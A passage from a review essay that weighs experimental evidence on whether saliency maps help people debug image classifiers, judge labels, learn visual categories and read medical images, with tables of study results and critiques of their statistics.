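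That doesn't explain why maps lowered accuracy. With random alternatives, the classifier's wrong label was probably often the only option that resembled the object, and five maps may have distracted people from this clue. Consistent with this, when the classifier had confused things that look alike, accuracy was 66% with maps and 84% without. But accuracy was also lower with maps (41% against 59%) when the surroundings had apparently misled the classifier, as when it answered "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. Highlighting the surroundings should have helped there, though this result comes from only 18 photographs.

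### What if the map were ideal?

Poor maps might explain some of these disappointing results, so Im and colleagues also drew artificial maps that were as informative as they could make them. They recruited 43 people with experience in machine learning and showed them two ResNet-18 networks. One had learned to detect buses and trains, while the other, trained on mislabelled photographs, detected cars, vans and trucks instead. After 32 examples, participants judged which network a company should deploy and which was more likely to be right about particular photographs. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the first network's answer.

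The artificial maps followed simple rules. In the first task, when a network reported a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle if the image contained one. When a network reported neither, its map highlighted some other object. If the two networks agreed, the more confident one had the brighter map. Comparing the two maps therefore always revealed the right answer.

| Maps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
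|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Ideal, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No row differs significantly from the first after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that maps are useless, because each row comes from only five to seven people. The published margins of error are about ten points either way, which matches a calculation that treats every answer as independent. Each person gave 12 or more answers, so the true uncertainty is larger. A 12-point benefit from SmoothGrad on the examples and a 19-point loss when people had it throughout could both easily be real.

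The result for ideal maps in the first task is more informative because it doesn't depend on a comparison. The maps showed people the answer on every photograph, but people still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Participants weren't told the rule the maps followed, and their descriptions of it varied widely.

Im and colleagues report that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately, but only the ideal maps did so, and only in the first task. Five of the 12 people who saw ideal maps mentioned how one network responded to cars and other vehicles, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with real maps. In the blur task, five of the six people without maps noticed the useful pattern, which was that blurring never changed an answer of "no bus or train". Only three of the 24 with real maps noticed it. Some of the others had theories about viewing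 angles or streaks of colour. Studying individual maps may have distracted them from the answers.

### Snow and captions

The belief that maps are good for debugging comes largely from an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten new photographs, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME maps of the same photographs.

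| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

Nobody answered the questions a second time without maps, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs again. But Colin and colleagues found a large benefit in their version of the task, where one group saw maps and another didn't, so most of the change probably came from the maps. The task was also easy. Snow fills much of the picture, and almost half the students had thought of it before they saw any map.

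Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested a harder case by training networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each. In some training collections the word always matched the picture, and in others it was often wrong. To find out what a network relied on, the researchers removed the captions and checked whether its accuracy dropped. Fifty online workers then studied maps made by Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

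Participants identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever maps from one method conveyed the correct answer, maps from the other did not. The study had no group without maps, so it doesn't show whether the maps misled people or merely failed to help.

The question was hard because it asked people to compare amounts. Suppose a caption covers 500 pixels with an attribution of 0.8 each, and a cab covers 5,000 pixels with 0.1 each. The caption looks eight times as bright, but its total is 400 and the cab's is 500. A viewer would have to add up faint brightness over a large area to answer correctly. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) repeated the test, apparently with an AI model answering in place of people, and reported 71.67% correct for Grad-CAM and 65.83% for Integrated Gradients.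 Both scores are better than 52%, but they aren't evidence about human viewers.

### Would people reject a faulty classifier?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) first tested whether maps reveal several kinds of fault. They trained a network on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. Maps from most of the 15 methods they tried highlighted the background. Wrong training labels were much harder to detect, because maps of a mislabelled training photograph looked much like maps of the same photograph from a network that had learned its correct label.

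The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the classifier's labels and maps, then answered whether they would recommend the classifier for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
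| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These are median ratings. Testers who rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels overwhelmingly cited its incorrect answers, so they hardly needed the maps. Ratings varied more for the classifier that relied on the background, and some testers still recommended it.

The paper concludes that people fail to identify defective classifiers using maps. That seems too strong for the background shortcut, since the median rating fell by two points with two of the three methods, and most testers said the map had not highlighted what they expected. But every tester saw maps, so we don't know what the ratings would have been with labels alone.

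Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added that control and also varied whether people knew what to look for. They randomly assigned 200 people to two groups and told only one about possible spurious features. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The study again used dog-breed classifiers and the same five-point scale.

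| Median rating | Not warned: sound | Not warned: shortcut | Warned: sound | Warned: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Labels and SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

People with maps rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they had been warned. People with labels alone did not rate it lower. But the maps lowered ratings only to the middle of the scale, which means these testers were undecided about the faulty classifier and had not caught it. The only group whose median rating fell below the middle had received a warning and a different kind of explanation, which scores how strongly the classifier responds to a named concept.

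### Confirming a suspicion and finding the unsuspected

The 2022 study also measured what the maps contained, independently of any viewer. The researchers trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. To verify the reliance, they added the feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched:

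spurious score = share of those images that switch to the feature's class.

A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every feature.

Someone who already suspects the tag can look at a map of an image that contains it. On the hand X-rays, the faulty networks' maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with a similarity of about 0.65 to 0.81 (1 means identical). But the maps of sound networks often highlighted the tag too. On the dog photographs, gradient maps of the network that ignored the tag were slightly closer to the ideal (0.76) than those of the network that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence of a fault unless a sound network's map leaves the tag unhighlighted.

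The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a more encouraging example with a planted marker. On marked images, the brightest point fell on the marker 96% of the time with a plain gradient map and 100% with Grad-CAM. Even on unmarked images, 92% of Grad-CAM's brightest points fell where the marker would have been, compared with 56% of the gradient map's. The textbook adds that the tools work "only if you know to check". The spurious score, which doesn't need a map, is a more direct check.

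Maps would be most valuable for finding a feature that nobody has thought of. The husky experiments show that they can help people do this. In Colin and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM helped laypeople learn to predict a classifier that relied on the background. But the conditions were favourable, because the background was easy to see and appeared in every picture, and half of the pictures exposed the classifier's mistakes.

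Faults are harder to find when any of these conditions is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a red patch in a farm-animal classifier's training photographs, then computed a Grad-CAM map for a test photograph of a sheep misclassified as a cow. The map could not show the patch because the test photograph did not contain it. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to the training images that most influenced it. Other features are present in the test image but hard to see or locate. Every method in the 2022 study did poorly on the blurred background, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray.

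For features missing from the test image, the 2022 study compared maps of clean images from faulty and sound networks. It concluded that the maps do not reveal the fault. The results are less clear, because on the hand X-rays three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. The study classes these as weak, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used an automated score to argue that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. But a developer normally has only one network and no sound version to compare it with, and a difference between two maps doesn't show that a hospital tag caused it.

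People also cannot inspect the maps for a whole image collection. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes an early remedy from 2019, software that grouped similar maps so that a person had to look only at the groups. The paper's own method uses known sensitive attributes, so it characterises shortcuts that someone already has in mind. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark spurious concepts in two image classifiers. Its instructions explained the wolf-and-snow problem and told people to mark visual concepts that were not on the object, so the study tested whether they could recognise a fault once they knew what kind to expect.

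Other recent methods use maps as one clue among several or do without them. *UNBOX* (2026) generates images that a classifier labels with high confidence, then combines their Grad-CAM maps with descriptive words. For "baseball player", this showed that the classifier relied on general cues of outdoor sport, which led it to confuse the class with soccer. *SpurLens* (2025) looks for shortcuts in multimodal language models by comparing their performance on images with and without a given cue. Across 20 pairs of objects and cues, its measurements had a correlation of 0.988 with ones based on human labels of where the cue was present.

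*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) argues that human inspection of explanations doesn't scale. It instead searches a vision transformer's internal connections for features that the network relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased images. The search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier work had also identified. People still have to decide whether relying on such a feature is a fault. A feeder does make a hummingbird more likely, so whether a classifier should use it depends on where the images will be taken.

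## Do maps help people judge everyday images?

Experiments with faces, dogs, birds and household objects have found that maps give little help to people who only want to know what an image shows, except when people use the maps to learn. Such help could take two forms. For someone trying to name the bird in a photograph, a map might point to a detail they had missed, or it might highlight something absurd, which would warn them to ignore the classifier's answer.

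### Guessing a stranger's age

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. A Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network, was about as good at this as people. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half of them and less accurate on the other half.

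Every prediction came from this one network, but the maps shown with the predictions differed in quality. The good maps, made by Integrated Gradients, highlighted the eyes, lines in the skin and the area around the mouth. The spurious maps came from a second network, trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age, and they often highlighted the wall behind the person. The random maps did not depend on the network or the photograph, and highlighted a patch near the edge.

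| What people saw | Average error in years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | 9.4–10.5 |
| Network's prediction | 8.4 | 7.8–9.0 |
| Prediction and good map | 8.0 | 7.5–8.5 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 | 8.0–9.1 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 | 8.1–9.2 |

The prediction helped, but adding a map of any quality made no significant difference. The last three rows are in the order we would expect if map quality mattered a little, and the trial could have missed a small effect. Chu and colleagues planned it to detect differences of one year, and the results for good and random maps differed by 0.7 years. Two other groups did as well as the good-map group (8.0 years) without any map. One saw the network presented as a fallible teammate called Pat, and the other saw a range of ages instead of a single prediction.

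The maps also had no significant effect on trust, even where the network was far off. The researchers measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. People rated the good maps 5.37 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, and the random ones 4.71. Some noticed the problem, including one who wrote that the network "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but that the ages sounded mostly correct. That response was sensible because the predictions did come from a decent network. The researchers had also described the network's performance to participants, which may have influenced them more than a strange map did.

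### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether labels from a ResNet-34 were correct. About half judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the label, the network's confidence, a short definition and three sample images of the class.

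Some people also saw a map made by Grad-CAM or by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible. Others saw a map of the most conspicuous object, computed without using the classifier. Another group saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, which are the training images of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to the photograph's.

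The network classified only a third of the images correctly. It made ordinary errors on another third, and the researchers had subtly altered the remaining third to make it fail.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map computed without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
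| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet images, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map, but people shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM maps. On dog images, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than people shown no explanation.

How often people accepted the network's labels on the unaltered photographs suggests why:

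| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Map computed without the classifier | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
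| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

Laypeople accepted most of the wrong dog labels even without a map, and Extremal Perturbation raised that share by nine percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues note that the maps often highlighted a broad area of the dog's body without picking out any feature that identifies the breed. Nearest neighbours had a similar weakness, because they often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one.

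Grad-CAM looks more useful for an ordinary mix of ImageNet photographs, where the network is usually right. Nguyen and colleagues estimated people's accuracy on such a mix by reweighting their results and leaving out the altered images. The estimate was 88.8% with Grad-CAM and 84.8% with only the label and confidence. A simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 80.8%.

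Most of Grad-CAM's four-point advantage comes from easy photographs that the network had labelled correctly and confidently. People accepted 98.0% of these labels with Grad-CAM and 92.2% without it, a difference of roughly six mistaken rejections, since each figure rests on about a hundred answers. The map that ignored the classifier raised acceptance to 95.7%, more than half of the same improvement, which suggests that people partly found a label more believable because something highlighted the object. On dogs, after the same reweighting, people with maps scored below the simple rule's 81.1%, and only people with nearest neighbours scored above it, at 82.9%.

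Expertise in machine learning did not obviously help. Eleven researchers in the field did the ImageNet task. The five who were shown Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who were shown nearest neighbours. These groups are tiny, and none of the experts did the task without an explanation.

### Which of these maps belongs to the right answer?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they already knew about lorikeets or spaniels. Each of its studies had 50 online participants.

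In one task, people saw a photograph with a single map and said how confident they were that the classifier was right. For bird species, people shown Grad-CAM maps believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. People shown maps from a BagNet, a network that computes its map before its prediction, believed 75.6% of the right predictions and 57.6% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, people believed 55.2% of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 64.4% with the BagNet.

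Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their study can't show that the maps caused it because there was no group without maps. People with neither a name nor a map would have had nothing to judge. Participants may also lean towards "correct" when they are unsure. The small gap between right and wrong predictions is more informative. With Grad-CAM on birds, it was only five points, so the maps barely helped people tell the two apart.

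In the other task, people saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four candidate classes. They chose the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the classifier had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the results for Grad-CAM on birds:

| Question | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
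| Which class did the classifier predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the classifier is right, both questions have the same answer. When it was wrong, people using the maps could still identify its prediction about half the time, but they did no better than chance at identifying the true species. If the map for the predicted class tends to look the most convincing, people who choose on that basis will tend to repeat the classifier's errors.

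Accuracy was lower on ImageNet, at 51.2% for right predictions and 30.0% for wrong ones, and telling people what the photograph showed did not improve it. On birds, people identified BagNet's prediction only 50.4% of the time when it was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, even though the second question should have been easy with BagNet maps, because the network always predicts the class with the most strongly activated map. Participants still valued explanations. They wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving.

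### Maps as lessons

Maps have worked better for teaching. In the teaching experiments, people study images with maps and then take a test without the maps, so the test measures what they have learned.

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught online workers to distinguish five butterfly species, three retinal conditions or three Chinese characters. Each learner guessed the class of 20 images. After each guess, some learners saw only the correct label, while others also saw a map for that label, which flashed on and off over the image every half second. The maps were made from a ResNet-18 using a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The learners then classified 20 new images without help. Each experimental condition had about 40 people.

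| Test accuracy | Random images, label only | Random images, label and map | Selected images, label only | Selected images, label and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of the map, because both used randomly chosen teaching images. Maps added about 12 points each for retinal scans and characters. The two-point gain for butterflies could easily be chance.

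Different algorithms chose the teaching images for the last two columns. The one used with maps favoured typical images with compact maps, so its results mix the benefits of the maps and of better examples. It failed on the Chinese characters, apparently because its fourth image was an unusually difficult example that most learners got wrong. When the researchers replaced the network's measure of similarity with one based on human judgements, and rated the maps' clarity by hand, accuracy rose to 65.4%. The comparison algorithm, which showed no maps, reached 53.1% with the human-based measure.

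A map can teach more if it shows only what separates two classes. In *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) observe that ordinary Grad-CAM maps of birds cover most of the bird and hardly change from one likely species to another. Their contrastive maps combine the maps for two species with a score for the classifier's confidence, and keep the regions that support one species but not the other.

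Researchers used these maps to teach people to tell apart two similar warblers that colour alone does not distinguish. Before the lesson, every participant answered "don't know" to every bird. During the lesson, learners studied ten pairs of birds with everything outside the chosen regions darkened. They then scored 95% on 20 new photographs without highlighting, compared with 77% for people who had studied whole photographs and 60% for people who had seen randomly chosen regions. Guessing would give 50%. The random regions served as a control, showing that darkening most of the picture doesn't help by itself.

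The dog-breed experiment also involved fine distinctions that most laypeople didn't know, but maps did not help there. One difference is that the teaching maps always explained the correct label, while the maps in the dog experiment explained the network's answer, which was wrong for two-thirds of the images. Another is that learners saw many examples with the correct answer, so they could work out which highlighted feature mattered, whereas someone judging a single dog has to know that already.

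### What 68 studies add up to

Müller searched the literature in February 2024 for experiments that measured how maps from real classifiers affect human performance, and found 68 in 52 publications. Of these, 47 compared maps with a condition that had no explanation:

| Outcome reported | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| Some null result | 33 | 70.2% |
| Some cost | 14 | 29.8% |

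The shares add up to 155% because one study can report several outcomes. If maps helped people overall but harmed them in one condition, Müller counted the study under both outcomes. The table's 70% is therefore the share of studies that found no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition, not the rate at which maps fail. A study that tests more conditions has more chances to find no effect in one of them.

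The shares also do not measure effect size. A gain of one point counts as much as a gain of twenty, and a study of ten people counts as much as a study of a thousand. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance. Some of the null results probably come from samples too small to detect an effect. Müller warns against reading much into the shares and relies on comparing the tasks instead.

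The review found that maps consistently helped with only one kind of image-focused task, teaching. They did not help people recognise everyday objects, except in two studies that compared them only with chance or with randomly chosen regions. They usually didn't help with difficult images either, whether laypeople were telling birds apart or specialists were looking for mines in sonar images.

### Right answers, wrong answers

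Müller also found that a map's effect depends on whether the classifier is right, in opposite ways for the two kinds of task.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-focused task | No help, sometimes harm | Maps often help |
| Image-focused task | Maps sometimes help | No help, sometimes harm |

Müller attributes the difference to what people need from a map. An odd map helps people judge the classifier because it warns them that the classifier may be doing something odd. To judge the image, though, they need to find the right evidence, and a map can lead them to it only if the classifier found it first. Older research on visual cueing, in which a machine marks possible targets for a human inspector, found the same dependence in image tasks. Correct marks helped inspectors, while incorrect ones made them miss real targets and report false ones.

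The evidence for the image-focused row is thin. Müller cites a study of doctors reading eye photographs, the two teaching experiments, and experiments in which people learned to predict how a classifier sorts leaves. But Müller classes the leaf experiments as classifier-focused, and the teaching experiments included no explanations of wrong answers. Only the study of doctors compares right and wrong answers directly.

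The acceptance rates reported by Nguyen and colleagues fit the pattern. Grad-CAM improved people's judgements of correct labels by about three points on both collections of images, but worsened their judgements of wrong labels by one or two points. The same would happen if the map simply made people more likely to accept any label.

A general shift in attitude could also explain much of the classifier-focused row. In the experiment by Folke and colleagues, maps raised correct guesses about ordinary misclassified photographs from 27% to 44% and lowered them for correctly classified ones from 97% to 95%. If the maps had only made people more suspicious, doubling their odds of guessing "error" on every photograph, the rates would have gone from 27% to about 43% and from 97% to about 94%, very close to the observed results. So the crossed pattern may arise partly because maps make people more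 trusting in one kind of task and more doubtful in the other, without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones in either.

Three exceptions involve wrong answers in tasks that Müller counts as classifier-focused, where maps should have helped. Maps did not help people predict a classifier that confused two kinds of fox, they made it harder to guess what a classifier had mistaken an object for, and in *HIVE* people believed most of the wrong predictions. Müller suspects that the bird maps, like the fox maps, looked nearly the same whether the answer was right or wrong. In interviews, AI developers described an exception in the other direction, saying that maps can reveal a fault even when the classifier's answer is right.

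Müller reconciles most of these findings by distinguishing the causes of error. A map can expose an error caused by a misleading background, because the highlight is in the wrong place, but it can't explain why a classifier confused two animals that differ only in the details of the face. Maps also made people's judgments worse on the few photographs in which the surroundings had misled Shen and Huang's classifier, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly.

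### Did the task require knowing where to look?

Defenders of maps can reply that maps could not have helped with most of these image-focused tasks. Anyone can find the face in a portrait. The hard part of guessing an age is turning wrinkles into a number of years, and a map can't do that. If location didn't matter to the task, that would also explain why even random maps did so little harm in the trial by Chu and colleagues. Müller found two other studies in which degrading the maps hardly affected performance.

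Maps should matter more when people have to search for something. In a 2019 experiment with experienced chess players, one kind of map helped them choose moves, while two others led to worse choices by highlighting too many or too few positions. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, published in 2024, simulated a chocolate factory where people inspected bars for faults. According to Müller, inspectors did worse with misplaced highlights than with no highlights, and misplaced highlights hurt performance more than any other kind of system error. The highlights were simulated, so the experiment shows how much location can matter in such a task, but not how often real maps highlight the right place.

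*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) tested heatmaps with workers from an electronics factory, who made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. It reports that workers who saw heatmaps performed better than those who saw only the classifier's answer. Small product defects are close to an ideal case for a map, because workers have to search for them but can usually recognise them once found.

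The reply is plausible, but it could become circular if researchers see that maps helped with a task and only then decide that the task required people to know where to look. Müller had to infer each task's demands from its published description, and concedes that he may have made mistakes. Müller proposes comparing tasks that look alike but differ in their cognitive demands, such as whether people need to know where to look. That would avoid the circularity only if researchers classified the tasks before they saw the results.

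## Do maps help clinicians read medical images?

Clinicians tend to rate evidence maps favourably, but studies that can separate the map's effect from that of the classifier's answer have found that the map adds little or nothing to diagnostic accuracy. Maps ought to be useful in medicine, because many diseases first appear as small marks that a tired reader can miss. Accepting a wrong answer can also do serious harm to patients.

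### What 51 studies measured

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of a classifier's decisions about medical images. They found 51 studies, 37 of which used attribution maps. Nearly half of the studies appeared in 2025. Most were small, and 33 had ten or fewer evaluators.

The table gives the results of the studies that measured each outcome explicitly. It covers all kinds of explanation, not only maps.

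| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong answers | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first three rows mostly record clinicians' opinions, which are poor evidence of whether an explanation helps them. In one of the reviewed studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of output.

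The row on diagnostic decisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of its studies measured how often clinicians agreed with the classifier and others had no prediction-only control. The review also places 21 of the 51 studies in categories with no diagnostic task or measure of behaviour. Since 34 and 21 add up to 55, at least four studies must appear in both counts.

Ud Din and colleagues rated each study's risk of bias against five criteria that depended on its design. Meeting four or five criteria meant a low risk, three meant a moderate risk, and fewer meant a high risk. They then raised the ratings of small studies, to high for those with fewer than ten clinicians and to at least moderate for those with 10 to 19. They reported 31 high, 13 moderate and eight low ratings. These add up to 52, so they seem to have counted one study twice.

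A low-risk rating doesn't mean that a study tested whether explanations improve diagnosis. The criteria depend on the study's design, so a well-run opinion survey can earn that rating, as a survey of 97 clinicians about Grad-CAM maps did. The largest of the eight low-risk studies had 118 participants, who were not medical experts. The retinal study by Djoumessi and colleagues is one of the few with a prediction-only control, but it would be rated high-risk under the size rule because it had six readers.

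### What the map adds to the answer

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, 35 neurosurgeons had to distinguish glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from lower-grade tumours of the same family. For each scan, a surgeon first gave an unaided judgement, then could revise it after seeing the classifier's answer and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. Adding the map raised average accuracy from 87.7% to 88.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

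The paper also reports how the surgeons' 759 decisions changed, which makes it possible to work out how often they agreed with the classifier when it was right and when it was wrong:

| Stage | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the answer | 576 of 670 (86.0%) | 39 of 89 (43.8%) |
| After the answer | 612 of 670 (91.3%) | 47 of 89 (52.8%) |
| After the map | 616 of 670 (91.9%) | 46 of 89 (51.7%) |

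Surgeons shifted towards the classifier's answer whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the map then changed only 13 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. The map did not increase over-reliance and reduced it only slightly, if at all.

The classifier was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so the last column is weak evidence about errors in general. The fixed order may also have made the map look less effective, because a surgeon who has just given the same judgement twice may be reluctant to change it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this reluctance from a failure of the map. Many surgeons also weren't very interested in the maps. When asked before each map whether they wanted an explanation, 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, although they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the classifier.

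In the retinal study, readers were 2.8 points more accurate when the boxes were added to the classifier's answer and confidence. Djoumessi and colleagues don't report a significance test for this difference. If we treat the 360 answers in each condition as independent, the p-value is about 0.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The average hides differences between healthy and diseased eyes. The figures for moderate disease follow from the other rows and the overall averages.

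| Eyes | Unaided | Answer and confidence | Answer, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease | about 78% | about 82% | about 81% |

The paper emphasises that accuracy on mild disease improved significantly over unaided reading only when readers had the boxes. But the direct comparison between having the boxes and having only the answer gave p = 0.13, so the result does not show that the boxes caused the improvement. A gain of nearly 12 points would matter a lot in screening, but a study with more readers would have to confirm it.

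The paper also reports that, on images the classifier got right, adding the boxes to its answer significantly improved accuracy (p < 0.0001). This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Over all 360 answers, the boxes added only about ten correct ones, and the paper found practically no difference on the images the classifier got wrong (p = 0.95). The gain on the images it got right was therefore roughly ten answers out of 270, far too few for such a small p-value. The p-value may be a misprint.

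Faster reading is the better-supported benefit. With boxes, the average time fell from 16.3 to 11.2 seconds for healthy eyes and from 17.5 to 12.1 seconds for mild disease. The drop from 11.7 to 10.1 seconds for moderate disease was not significant. Practice could explain part of this gain if the ophthalmologists did the three tasks in the order the paper lists them, but this is less likely because they were no faster with the answer alone than unaided.

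Other controlled studies in the 2026 review were no more encouraging. In 2023, Natali and colleagues found that coloured saliency maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists who already had the classifier's predictions. In 2025, Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed help with breast cancer diagnosis, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest version, and found them harder to understand.

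Some results are positive. In 2025, Liu and co-workers reported significantly better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three medical centres with a system that included Grad-CAM. Two smaller studies, with four and nine clinicians, found that accuracy improved after maps were introduced, but a before-and-after comparison may not separate the effect of the map from that of the classifier's answer.

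### A map in the emergency department

Ud Din and colleagues treat an emergency-department trial as important real-world evidence against maps. According to them, physicians in the trial did not change their diagnoses after seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps. The original paper, from the first wave of COVID-19, describes a different kind of map and does not report that result.

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes coloured maps made available beside chest X-rays at two hospitals in Southern California. Each pixel's colour showed the estimated probability of pneumonia at that point. The maps were the classifier's prediction itself, not an attribution computed to explain a separate prediction, so we can't learn from them what an evidence map adds to a prediction.

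Over one month, 24 senior physicians and 21 residents answered short surveys about 202 X-rays. In 41 responses (20%), the physician reported that the map had contributed to a decision. Of these, 12 mentioned the treatment plan, 11 further tests and 11 the length of the patient's stay in the department (a response could mention more than one). Only six, or 3% of all responses, mentioned the final diagnosis.

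Carlile and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy and had no control group. Several physicians reported ordering a COVID-19 test because of the map, and some of those tests were positive, but nobody knows how many of the tests they would have ordered anyway. Physicians could decline the survey, so those who answered may have been unusually enthusiastic or critical. The study shows that busy physicians found the tool easy to use, but not whether it made their decisions better or worse.

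### Seeing disease in healthy eyes

A map can help readers detect disease but make them less accurate on healthy patients. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten ophthalmologists read 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. The study compared reading unaided, reading with the classifier's grades, and reading with the grades plus an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

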